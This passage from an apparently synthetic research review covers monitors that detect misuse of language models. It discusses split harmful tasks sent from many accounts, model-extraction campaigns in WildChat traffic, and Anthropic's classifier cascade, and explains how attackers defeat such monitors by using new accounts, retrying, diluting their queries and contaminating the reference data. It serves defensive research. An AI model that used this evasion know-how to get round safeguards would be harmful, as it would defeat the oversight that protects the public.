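| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ranges cover several threshold settings. With ten benign conversations per attack conversation, clustering caught 6 to 12 percentage points more campaigns at similar false-alarm rates. With 50 tasks, that is about three to six more campaigns.

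Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as benign traffic grows. The table doesn't show this directly, because the rows for heavier traffic use a stricter false-alarm rate. But heavier traffic does make campaigns harder to catch. With 100 benign conversations per attack conversation, the monitor needed a false-alarm rate of 4.30% to catch 85% of campaigns, while in lighter traffic it caught up to 87.2% at a rate of about 3%. More benign traffic includes more innocent conversations that resemble an attack enough to look slightly suspicious.

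The standard monitor caught the same 85% only at a false-alarm rate of 9.01%. In a test with 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones, it would trigger refusals in about 2,450 benign conversations, compared with 1,170 for the clustering monitor. The clustering monitor is a large improvement, but most of its refusals would still affect genuine users.

Clustering also led to earlier detection. The researchers counted the attacker's turns before the first refusal, using the full length of the attack if the monitor missed it. In the heavier traffic, the count was 25.4 turns with the clustering monitor, about 32% lower than the 37.2 with the standard monitor. Part of the reduction comes from missing fewer attacks, since the clustering monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in this comparison and the standard monitor caught 68.3%.

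Stopping an attack at the right moment is difficult even when all of it happens in one conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) marks the interval between an agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. An alarm should come within this interval to prevent the harm without interrupting work that is still harmless. The best monitors distinguished split tasks from benign ones with an AUC of 0.95, but all the monitors were poor at raising their first alarm within the interval.

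### Two months of expert testing

Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months. The testers could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally could not. Parts of one campaign sometimes ended up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers compared each request with a set of related clusters and removed duplicates from the stored evidence.

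The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers tried to mislead the second model with false evidence. The researchers were surprised that it helped against ordinary jailbreaks too, which it did because testers reused similar wording when they switched accounts. The more related activity accumulated across sessions, the more likely the monitor was to flag a request, but a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after a certain point.

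Brown and colleagues conclude that the monitor helps but doesn't solve the problem. The monitor depends on related requests being similar enough to land in the same or neighboring clusters, and a determined attacker may be able to hide that similarity.

### A test with benign requests for the same parts

The choice of benign requests also matters for stateful monitors such as *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ignores accounts and searches all earlier traffic for related requests. One of its two embedding models was trained to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when they have little in common on the surface. The other finds near-copies of earlier requests so that TwinGate can repeat its earlier decision.

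TwinGate caught about 77% of split harmful tasks in its designers' test, with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. The benign requests came from general collections of instructions and conversations, and included everyday tasks split the same way as the harmful ones. The researchers did not select benign users who needed the same information as the attackers.

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate and other defenses against such users. The same study includes the proof, described earlier, that identical traffic can come from one attacker or from several strangers.

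The researchers began with synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity, which they ran only in an isolated environment. A task qualified if two commercial models refused it, a local model couldn't complete it alone, and the local model could complete it with separate answers from a commercial model. Automated tests checked each answer and the finished result. The researchers then wrote harmless requests for the same pieces of software and used the same tests to confirm that the answers worked. They kept 91 tasks for which every part had at least ten such requests. These tasks had 365 parts and 11,393 matching benign requests in total.

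For each part, the researchers repeatedly changed which request belonged to the attacker without changing anything the defense could see, so a defense couldn't succeed by learning how the attacker's requests were written.

They allowed each defense to block at most 1% of the matching benign requests and 0.5% of ordinary traffic from real users. An attack succeeded if the attacker obtained every part of the task. The ten policies consisted of eight practical defenses, a baseline with no defense, and a privileged policy that was told exactly which part each request asked for. The table shows the results on the main test set when the attacker had one attempt per part:

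| Policy | Attack success rate | Matching benign requests blocked | Ordinary requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.32% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, one request at a time | 100% | 0% | 0.50% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering monitor | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge with a summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.64% | 0.14% |
| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | 0% |
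| Judge with a record of requested capabilities | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Matching requests to known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% | 0% |
| Exact knowledge of each part, all users combined | 0% | 22.3% | 0% |

The best policy that stayed within both limits reduced the attack success rate only to 97.6%, about what random blocking would achieve. Tasks had four parts on average, so randomly blocking 0.64% of requests would stop about 2.5% of attacks (1 − 0.9936⁴).

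The researchers also tested 11 families of tasks that the defenses had not encountered. Every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them within two. Poorly chosen thresholds were only part of the problem. Even when the researchers chose the best threshold for these particular tasks, 96.3% of attacks succeeded when the defenses blocked 1% of the matching benign requests, and 60.3% succeeded when they blocked 10%.

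### Recognizing a part without knowing who will use it

The defenses were often good at recognizing what a request was for. Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for parts of the forbidden tasks from ordinary traffic with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. But the defenses blocked attackers and matching benign users at nearly the same rate, with a median ratio of 1.03 between the two rates across 1,381 threshold settings on the new tasks.

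That result follows largely from the experiment's design, because the researchers chose which of the equivalent requests counted as the attacker's. The experiment shows what happens when genuine users want the same things as attackers, but it can't measure how often this happens.

The privileged policy shows why perfect recognition isn't enough. It keeps a list of every part that the service has released and blocks any request that would complete a task. If it keeps one list for all users, it treats strangers as a single person, so it stops every attack but also blocks 22.3% of the matching benign requests. If it keeps a separate list for each account, every attack that uses a new account for each part succeeds. The researchers calculated that a defense that knows who will combine the answers would stop every attack without blocking anyone else.

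The 22.3% is a share of a special group of users. If requests for these parts are rare on a service, blocking a quarter of them affects few people overall. In one simulation, they made up 0.061% of benign traffic, so blocking 25.5% of them would stop only about 0.016% of all benign requests. Some providers might accept that, but the blocks would almost entirely affect people such as security engineers, who need these capabilities for legitimate work.

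### How far the two studies disagree

The clustering monitor blocked nothing in this test, but Sun and colleagues used an adapted version. It used only the users' requests, while the original also uses the agent's actions. Its judge was a small 2-billion-parameter model that received at most 400 characters of each request. The matching benign requests began with a long background passage, and in 2,488 of 2,491 cases the excerpt ended before the actual request. The three other judges in the table had the same 400-character limit.

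When Sun and colleagues removed the passage in a follow-up analysis, the four judges' scores still barely separated the original attack requests from the benign ones, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54. However, the table is weak evidence about how well a capable judge would do with the full text. TwinGate had a similar problem because its input was cut to the first 64 tokens, and after the researchers fixed this, it still had no useful threshold within the limits. The results for the privileged policy are more informative because the policy doesn't depend on a model reading the requests correctly.

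The main disagreement comes from three differences in the design of the tests.

**Shared traces.** In the test by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, one model working on one target produced all the requests in each campaign. Those requests could share file names, tools or subject matter, which an embedding can capture. Sun and colleagues deliberately removed anything that would link the attacker's requests more closely to one another than to other people's requests.

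The clustering monitor's benign traffic consisted of general coding and web tasks, so a group of slightly suspicious conversations about the same system would stand out. When ten or more genuine users ask for each part of the task, a similar group may consist entirely of unrelated users, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack.

Brown and colleagues counted a campaign as caught after one refusal, even if the attacker could have continued. Sun and colleagues let the attacker try a different request from a new account. In an easier version of their test, the defense that matches requests to known parts stopped every attack when the attacker had only one attempt. With a second attempt, 98.9% of attacks succeeded. An automated attacker that learned only from which requests passed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that didn't adapt.

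Retries also weaken defenses that rely on account history. In one simulation, genuine users who needed a part kept returning through recognizable accounts, while the attacker always used new ones. A rule against newcomers could stop every attack by blocking 0.8% of the matching benign requests. When the genuine users also arrived through new accounts, stopping every attack required blocking 17.5%. Even with the recognizable accounts, under a 1% limit on blocked requests, 37% of attacks succeeded with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

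The studies are therefore compatible. Clustering can find a campaign whose parts are unusual on a particular service and resemble one another. When the parts are common requests, they provide much less evidence of a campaign. A refusal stops an attack only if trying again is difficult. An operator can estimate how unusual the parts are by checking its own logs for how often established customers request them.

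### Remedies and what they cost

The remedies proposed in these studies add information beyond the requests themselves, make new accounts more expensive, or limit what people can do with an answer:

| Remedy | How it helps | Cost to privacy or access |
|---|---|---|
| Linking accounts through identity checks, payment methods, devices or IP addresses | Brings one person's requests into a single history | The provider collects more personal data, and people without the required documents or cards lose access |
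| Privacy-preserving credentials | Can limit accounts per person without revealing the person's identity to the provider | People who can't get a credential are excluded |
| Rate limits, or a good record before full access | Makes retries and new accounts slower or more expensive | New and occasional users get worse service |
| Scoped authorization | Gives sensitive capabilities only to approved users, for approved purposes | Approval takes time and may exclude students and independent researchers |
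| Restricted tools and sandboxes | Keeps the model's work in a controlled environment | Users have less freedom to use the results elsewhere |
| Reliable evidence of what happened to an answer | Can show whether someone combined the parts | The provider has to monitor users' later work |

Account links can also be wrong. If two colleagues share an IP address, a monitor that merges their histories may flag two unrelated projects as a suspicious combination. The clustering monitor avoids this because it doesn't use account links, but it has its own privacy problem. It stores suspicious conversations and shows them to another model when judging a different user's request.

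Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that even imperfect barriers help. Each new account may require another payment method or verification, and frequent switching between accounts may look unusual. They also point out that banks already have to verify their customers' identities, and a model provider could use those checks to establish who is behind an account. A provider could reserve the strictest checks for its most dangerous capabilities. Most users would then never encounter them, but people with a legitimate need for the same capabilities as an attacker would.

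## Tests on recorded chat traffic: finding extraction campaigns

Unlike decomposition, model extraction often has no forbidden goal that a monitor can look for. Someone who wants to copy a model's skill at mathematics may send it only ordinary math problems, so the monitor has to examine the topics and number of queries in a batch and the accounts that sent them.

Extraction is therefore a good test of whether ordinary-looking queries can go undetected in natural traffic. Researchers can assemble a campaign from public collections of questions, insert it into recorded conversations, and count how often a monitor raises an alarm. The results depend heavily on which recording they use, because a campaign stands out only if it differs from what genuine users were asking at the time.

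### WildChat as natural traffic

The best-known public chat log is WildChat, which also supplied benign conversations for the AdvGuard tests. Its creators used Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to offer free access to OpenAI's GPT models to people who agreed to share their chats. The first release contained about a million conversations, and a later one runs to July 2025. The log records each conversation's time, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the user's IP address, which researchers treat as an account.

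An IP address is a rough substitute for an account. Colleagues on an office network look like one account, and a person who changes networks looks like several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks, which accounted for about a fifth of the later release. The remaining 1.8 million addresses averaged only 1.4 conversations each, so a monitor would have almost no history to judge for most of them.

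The users are also unusual. Ai2, the research institute that publishes WildChat, says they were mainly developers and others connected to the IT sector. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat users with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% on WildChat and 3.5% on Copilot. A campaign to copy a model's programming skill might therefore blend in better on WildChat than on a typical consumer chatbot.

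Hicke and Tomlinson also found that 39% of conversations in the later release were templated, meaning that at least 100 conversations shared the same first 500 characters. One common template asks for synthetic data, so "benign" traffic may include people who collect a model's answers in bulk. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in sudden spikes after September 2024. The exception, a request to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, appears 145,547 times. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, also shows these Midjourney requests as a distinct cluster, so innocent queries can evidently be as alike as those of a coordinated campaign.

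### Comparing a window with benign traffic

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) judge a whole window of traffic at once. They convert every query into an embedding and use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how much the window's queries differ, as a group, from known benign queries.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD as the largest difference between two samples in the average value of any function from a certain class. If both samples come from the same distribution, no function in the class should have very different averages on them. Nobody has to search for the best function, because the squared MMD depends only on how similar the queries are to one another:

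MMD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2 × S(X, Y).

Here X is a benign batch, Y is the window under test, and S is the average similarity over all pairs of queries, leaving out each query's pairing with itself. The similarity of two embeddings x and y is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant h determines how quickly it falls, and Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of h.

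Suppose the average similarity is 0.30 within the benign batch, 0.36 within the window, and 0.28 between the two. Then MMD² is 0.30 + 0.36 − 2 × 0.28, or 0.10. For two benign batches, all three averages should be about 0.30, so MMD² should be near zero, but not exactly zero because any two random batches differ a little.

The threshold has to allow for these random differences. Liu and colleagues set it without using any attacks:

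1. They randomly put 80% of the benign queries in a reference pool and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. They draw 1,000 pairs of batches from the reference pool, with 1,500 queries in each batch, and calculate MMD² for every pair.
3. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, so 5% of the benign pairs exceed it.
4. For each new window, they average its MMD² against 20 reference batches, and flag the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

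When Liu and colleagues compared each window with a single reference batch, the false-alarm rate was 5.3%, close to the expected rate of about 5%. The rate fell to 0.3% when they averaged each window's score over 20 batches, because averaging removes much of the random variation from the score, but the threshold still comes from single comparisons, which vary more.

### Detection at different attack shares

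Liu and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and benign queries. They compared MMD with six other methods, including Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each query lies from the benign average and then averages these distances over the window. The table shows the share of windows that each method flagged:

| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
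| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more windows at the 5% share, but it also raised nearly 50 times as many false alarms, so the higher catch rate doesn't show that it separates the two kinds of window better.

The steep fall below 10% follows from the formula. If a share ρ of the window is attack queries and the rest is ordinary traffic, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window of attack queries alone. In the example above, a pure attack scored 0.10, so a window with 10% attack queries would score about 0.001, and one with 5% would score a quarter of that, or 0.00025.

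Larger windows help because they reduce random variation. On five of the 14 combinations, detection at the 5% share rose from 1.2% with windows of 100 queries to 74.4% with windows of 1,500.

The detection rates behind these averages differ greatly between attacks. At the 5% share, MMD caught every window when the attacker wrapped questions in a fixed template, but only 4% when the attack queries came from Wikipedia text and the benign ones were questions from two academic collections. Only one of the 14 combinations used real chats, medical questions from WildChat, as benign traffic. In that combination, MMD caught 46.7% of windows at the 5% share and all of them at 10%, with no false alarms. Most of the others used a single kind of text, such as film reviews or news articles, which varies far less than a general chatbot's traffic.

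### Accounts that move together

A window test doesn't identify the accounts responsible, and judging each account separately may not help either. Liu and colleagues tried PRADA, an older account-level detector designed to protect image classifiers. In its original form, it flagged 51.6% of benign users' query streams and 49.0% of attackers'.

Khilar looked for groups of accounts instead. The experiments simulate an attacker with 50 accounts who sends about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 per account. That is about as many as a typical genuine account sends, so volume doesn't distinguish the attacker's accounts from genuine ones. On recorded traffic, detectors that judged accounts one at a time caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

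The group monitor works as follows:

1. It combines the embeddings of an account's queries into a fingerprint of the account's topics.
2. It compares the fingerprint with all benign traffic from the previous four weeks. What remains is the account's deviation, a list of numbers showing which topics the account asks about more or less than usual.
3. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts and picks out a group that deviates in the same way.
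4. It scores the group by how concentrated its queries are on a broad topic, relative to how many are near-copies of one another.
5. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on past weeks.

The third step turned out to matter most. In Khilar's first version, called the two-scale test, accounts with large deviations counted for more. A person who asks about nothing but chemistry could dominate the calculation, while attackers could reduce their deviations by mixing in ordinary queries. A later version, called hollowed selection, uses only the direction of each deviation. For accounts a and b with deviations yₐ and y_b, it calculates the cosine similarity

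(yₐ · y_b) / (‖yₐ‖ × ‖y_b‖)

and ignores how unusual either account is alone. If half of an account's queries are math problems and the rest are ordinary, its deviation is smaller than that of an account that sends only math problems, but it points in much the same direction. Fifty such accounts still form a group.

A third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score. This can find a campaign that isn't the most obvious group of the week, but it also gives benign groups more chances to score high, so the threshold has to rise.

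### Seventeen unseen weeks

Khilar designed these monitors with a year of WildChat traffic, from April 2023 to April 2024, and tested them repeatedly on the last 24 weeks. Changing a detector after each check of the results partly fits it to the weeks being tested, so Khilar fixed every setting and ran one final evaluation on 17 later weeks, from May 6 to September 1, 2024, that were not used in the design. Those 17 weeks also end before most of the templated spikes in WildChat.

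The main campaign consisted of generated math problems. A second version replaced half of them with ordinary queries. The least detectable version used real users' prompts and matched natural traffic as closely as Khilar's theory allows while still favoring math. A campaign counted as caught only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised no alarm on the same traffic without it.

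| Traffic | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain math campaign | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Half ordinary queries | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Least detectable campaign | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Plain campaigns were easy to find even though each account looked normal. Only hollowed selection detected the diluted campaigns. Its detection rate for them varied from 50% to 57% when Khilar redrew the campaign's queries, and rose to 89% with a different embedding model and to 96% when the monitor examined larger weekly populations.

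On the weeks used for design, the two-scale test caught 21% of diluted campaigns and multi-outlier selection caught 36% to 42%. In the single final run, on unseen weeks, both caught none. Without that run, multi-outlier selection would have looked nearly as good as hollowed selection.

Seventeen weeks is a small sample. Khilar tested many windows from each week, but windows from the same week share users and topics, so they aren't independent. Even a monitor with no false alarms in 17 independent weeks could, in the long run, raise them in up to about 16% of weeks. The measured rate of about 2% is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a provider would see the same rate over several years.

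Even the least detectable campaign, with a detection rate of 4%, was distinguishable from natural traffic. Hollowed selection scored windows with this campaign higher than benign windows, with an AUC of 0.97, but the most extreme benign windows set the threshold, and the campaign's scores rarely exceeded it. Part of the difference in scores comes from how Khilar built the attacker's accounts. Each account sent prompts taken from many people, so it focused less on particular topics than a real person would. Accounts filled with random real prompts and no campaign also scored higher than benign ones, with an AUC of 0.88. Khilar didn't test a campaign with more realistic accounts, which might be harder to separate, or a monitor that added up evidence over several weeks, which might catch such a campaign.

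### False-alarm rates of 0.3% and 11.6%

Khilar also ran the MMD test on the weeks used for design. With a target of 1%, its false-alarm rate was 11.6%, nearly 40 times the rate that Liu and colleagues had reported. The two studies measured different things:

| | Liu and colleagues | Khilar |
|---|---|---|
| Benign traffic | 14 sets of queries, one from WildChat | WildChat, week by week |
| Source of the threshold | Random batches from 80% of the queries | Whole windows from the previous eight weeks |
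| Benign test windows | Random batches from the other 20% | Windows from the following week |
| Target false-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Measured false-alarm rate | 0.3% | 11.6% |

A random split puts queries from the same days, and possibly the same users, into both groups, so the reference batches and test windows differ only by chance. A live service has to compare this week's queries with earlier ones, and people's questions change over time (drift).

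WildChat traffic changed substantially between the spring of 2023 and the end of August 2024. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the share of conversations asking the model to write or edit text rose from 22.8% to 55.3%, while simple factual questions fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. The total variation distance between the start and end of that period is therefore at least 0.325, with no attacker involved. An MMD test with a threshold set on the first weeks of traffic could correctly flag the later traffic as different, but it would be a mistake to attribute that difference to an extraction campaign.

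Larger windows make false alarms from drift more likely. They reduce random variation, which helps to reveal a small campaign, but they don't reduce the real difference between benign traffic in two different months. With enough queries, even slight drift exceeds a threshold that allows only for chance.

When Khilar set thresholds once, using early weeks, they raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks, against a target of 1%. Mixing accounts from different weeks to create artificial benign traffic also failed, because it broke up the natural groups of users that a monitor must not flag. The best method Khilar tried used whole past weeks and compared each with the four weeks before it, just as the monitor would compare a new week. The size of the natural groups can also change. By one measure, genuine accounts in the unseen weeks were about 2.2 times as coordinated as expected by chance, up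 from 1.1 times in the weeks used for design.

However, drift may not explain all of the 11.6%. A threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms is hard to estimate from eight weeks. If all windows in a week have nearly the same score and nothing drifts, the newest of nine weeks will still have the highest score one time in nine, or 11%. Khilar's final evaluation used all earlier weeks, at least 31 of them, which by the same reasoning should lower the rate to a few percent. That evaluation did not include the MMD test, so its performance with the longer history is unknown.

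Khilar's version of the test also differed from the original in using another embedding model, one value of h instead of four, and reference batches of 500 queries. The MMD score itself remained useful. When Khilar chose thresholds with knowledge of the test weeks, so that each detector had exactly 1% false alarms, MMD caught 58% of math campaigns and the two-scale test caught 80%, but MMD had the higher AUC over all thresholds (0.94 against 0.88).

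The 0.3% is best read as the false-alarm rate for traffic that doesn't change. Khilar's figure is closer to what an operator with a short traffic history would face, but it comes from one implementation on one public log. An operator would have to repeat the weekly test on its own records to predict the rate for its own service.

### When past traffic already contains the attack

Updating the reference every week deals with drift, but recent traffic may already contain attacks. Including them in the reference can make a monitor miss later attacks, as with the probes described earlier.

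Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the supposedly benign reference pool. With 1% contamination, the detection rate for windows with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, it fell to 0.3%, because those windows now had the same mixture as the pool. Clean windows looked abnormal, and the false-alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 62.7%.

Khilar found the same weakness in the group monitors. When a growing campaign was present in the weeks used for calibration, detection fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection. Even in a long history, high-scoring attack windows can determine the threshold once they make up more than 1% of the total, because the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is the 99th percentile of past scores.

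An operator could keep a reference that predates the campaign, but it goes out of date. On the weeks used for design, a fixed early reference raised detection of a gradually growing campaign from 12% to 44%, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. Khilar recommends keeping a fixed reference alongside the updated one and checking how far the thresholds move. A steadily rising threshold may mean that users have changed or that someone is collecting the model's answers.

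### Alarms from legitimate evaluations

The monitors respond to a group of accounts that concentrates on a topic other users seldom ask about, which isn't the same as recognizing extraction. When Khilar replaced the generated math problems with questions that people had written, the two-scale test caught 94% of the campaigns, up from 79%. Generated questions from a broad collection of everyday instructions were caught only about 1% of the time, although an attacker could also train a model on the answers to those.

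A company deciding whether to buy access to a model may send it standard test questions from several accounts. Khilar simulated this with GSM8K, a public set of school math problems. In the unseen weeks, evaluations from ten accounts set off the three monitors 87% to 100% of the time, about as often as extraction did. With three accounts, hollowed selection raised an alarm 34% of the time, and the other two monitors did so about 90% of the time.

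Suppose customers run ten such evaluations for every extraction campaign, and the monitor flags every evaluation and campaign. Ten of every eleven alarms would come from customers' evaluations, even if ordinary users never caused one. The published false-alarm rate of about 2% doesn't include these cases. Khilar therefore treats an alarm as a reason for a person to investigate. The flagged accounts are a good place to start, because nearly all of them belonged to the attacker in the tests on extraction campaigns. However, the two-scale test typically flagged fewer than a third of the attacker's accounts.

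### Realistic attacker shares

The campaigns in these experiments were very large compared with the traffic around them. WildChat had only a few hundred sufficiently active accounts a week, so the attacker's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of each window. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, the same 50 accounts would make up 0.05%.

To create larger populations, Khilar combined accounts from different weeks while keeping the campaign the same size. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the two-scale test stopped working:

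| Accounts in the population | Attacker's share | Campaigns caught |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

Adding genuine users hid the campaign, but its queries remained just as distinctive. When Khilar specified which 50 accounts to score, they exceeded the threshold in every population. The test failed because it had to select a group itself, and it selected benign accounts instead.

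Multi-outlier selection found at least 93% of plain campaigns in all of these populations, but again only with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With a threshold that an operator could set in practice, its false-alarm rate was at least 5%, and it caught 3% to 10% of diluted campaigns. Khilar found no monitor that worked at attacker shares of 2.5% or less while keeping false alarms near the 1% target. Mixing weeks also removes some of the natural coordination among users, so campaigns could be even harder to detect in a real population of the same size.

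Detection worked much better when the monitor already knew some of the attacker's accounts. Khilar started with 30% of them, which a provider might identify through payment or network data, and searched for the most similar accounts. This recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign in populations of up to 10,000. The test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size, but it still suggests that query monitoring is more useful for extending a list of suspects than for finding the first one.

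### What staying undetected costs the attacker

An attacker who avoids detection may collect less useful answers. To measure this, Khilar trained a small student model on the questions and answers from each campaign. The student, SmolLM2-360M, has 360 million parameters and initially solved 3.5% of a sample of 400 GSM8K problems. The table shows its improvement after training on 3,000 queries:

| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the plain campaign's gain |
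|---|---|---|
| Plain math problems | 10.4 | 100% |
| Half ordinary queries | 7.6 | 73% |
| Best campaign that evaded every monitor | 4.4 | 42% |
| Least detectable campaign | 2.2 | 21% |

Campaigns that no monitor caught kept at most 42% of the gain, because too few questions were both useful for training and typical of real users. In WildChat, few people asked the kind of math questions that would help the student model.

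This result covers only one weak student and one skill. The gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers out of 400, averaged over two training runs. The answers came from public datasets and old chat logs, not from a current model under attack. A stronger student might also need fewer questions. Khilar found that Qwen2.5-0.5B, which already solved about a third of the problems, gained 9.8 points from 100 math questions and no more from 900. It gained about as much when half of the questions were ordinary chat, so hiding the extraction made no measurable difference for a student that only had to learn the expected form of the answer.

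In a different task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Liu and colleagues found that choosing queries to lower the MMD score reduced the attacker's risk of detection only modestly and made the copied model less accurate. Detection at the 5% attack share fell from 84% to 70%, and the copied model's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4%. The test still caught every window in which attack queries made up 10% or more.

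An attacker can also gain a lot before the first alarm. Hollowed selection caught the plain math campaign in its first week, but by then the attacker had sent about 1,640 queries. Khilar estimates that those queries would have improved the student by 8.8 points, more than half of the 15.9 points it gained from 10,000 queries.

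## Guardrails in production and under expert red-teaming

In the WildChat simulations, Khilar knew which windows contained a campaign and could count the ones a monitor missed. The operator of a live service doesn't know how many attacks its traffic contains, so it can't calculate a detection rate this way. Companies instead rely mainly on counting how often a guardrail flags real traffic and on red-teaming, in which they pay experts to try to get past the guardrail. Anthropic has published results from both for its Constitutional Classifiers, which makes them the best-documented guardrail in commercial use.

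### From two classifiers to one

The first version, from 2025, takes its name from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. It allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic used these rules to generate artificial training examples for two classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In a public contest, participants found one universal jailbreak, a method that works across many forbidden questions.

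Separate input and output classifiers can misjudge a text whose meaning depends on something they don't receive. The answer "Yes, but use twice as much of the second one" is harmless after a question about pancakes and might be dangerous after a question about poisons. A prompt can also be hard to interpret until the model starts to answer it.

The next version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first, then rechecks the prompt and response together as the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per query as in the older design. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more computation, because a larger model had to process every response.

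### The arithmetic of a cascade

To reduce this cost, Anthropic put a cheaper classifier in front of the expensive one, an arrangement called a cascade. In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and escalated about 10% of exchanges to it. If the expensive classifier costs one unit per exchange, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units.

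About 77% of that pays for the first stage, so a cheaper first stage would save the most.

The version published in January 2026 replaces the first stage with a linear probe on Claude's own activations, which costs almost nothing to run. It works as follows:

1. The probe scores each token as Claude writes, and the software smooths the scores with a moving average.
2. If the smoothed score stays below a threshold, the text goes to the user.
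3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
4. The software combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

With a moving average, one accidental spike has less effect than it did under Doda's any-token rule.

The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

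Both scores are taken before conversion to a probability, and positive numbers mean "harmful". Suppose a student's question about toxins gets 2.0 from the probe and −4.0 from the classifier. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of about 0.33. If the classifier had given 3.0, the final score would be 2.45, or about 0.92. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would allow the exchange in the first case and block it in the second.

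The final decision still uses the probe because its mistakes differ from the classifier's. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than two external classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on those same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. The probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so it would be a poor guardrail on its own.

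On live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For a million exchanges, that means:

- The probe passes 945,000 exchanges without a second check.
- The second stage examines 55,000 and lets about 54,500 of them through.
- The system flags the remaining 500.

If a flag from the probe were enough to block an exchange, users would face 110 times as many refusals. The average compute is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of what the first cascade used. That cascade already used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, so the total reduction is about 5.4 × 8, or 43-fold, in line with the 40-fold reduction that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

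The system can block only the attacks that the probe escalates to the second stage. If the probe escalated 95% of attacks and the second stage blocked 95% of those, the system would stop about 90% of all attacks.

### A month of live traffic

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which a new guardrail scores real traffic but its decisions don't affect users. Anthropic ran the system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026.

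This kind of test puts an upper limit on false alarms. Even if every flagged query was innocent, false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Nearly all traffic is presumably benign, so the share of benign queries that were flagged can't have been much higher than that.

The same figure reveals nothing about missed attacks. Here are two hypothetical services with identical flag rates:

| Per million exchanges | Service A | Service B |
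|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 400 | 4,000 |
| Attacks flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Benign exchanges flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Detection rate | 100% | 10% |

An operator who knows only the flag rate can't tell which service it is running.

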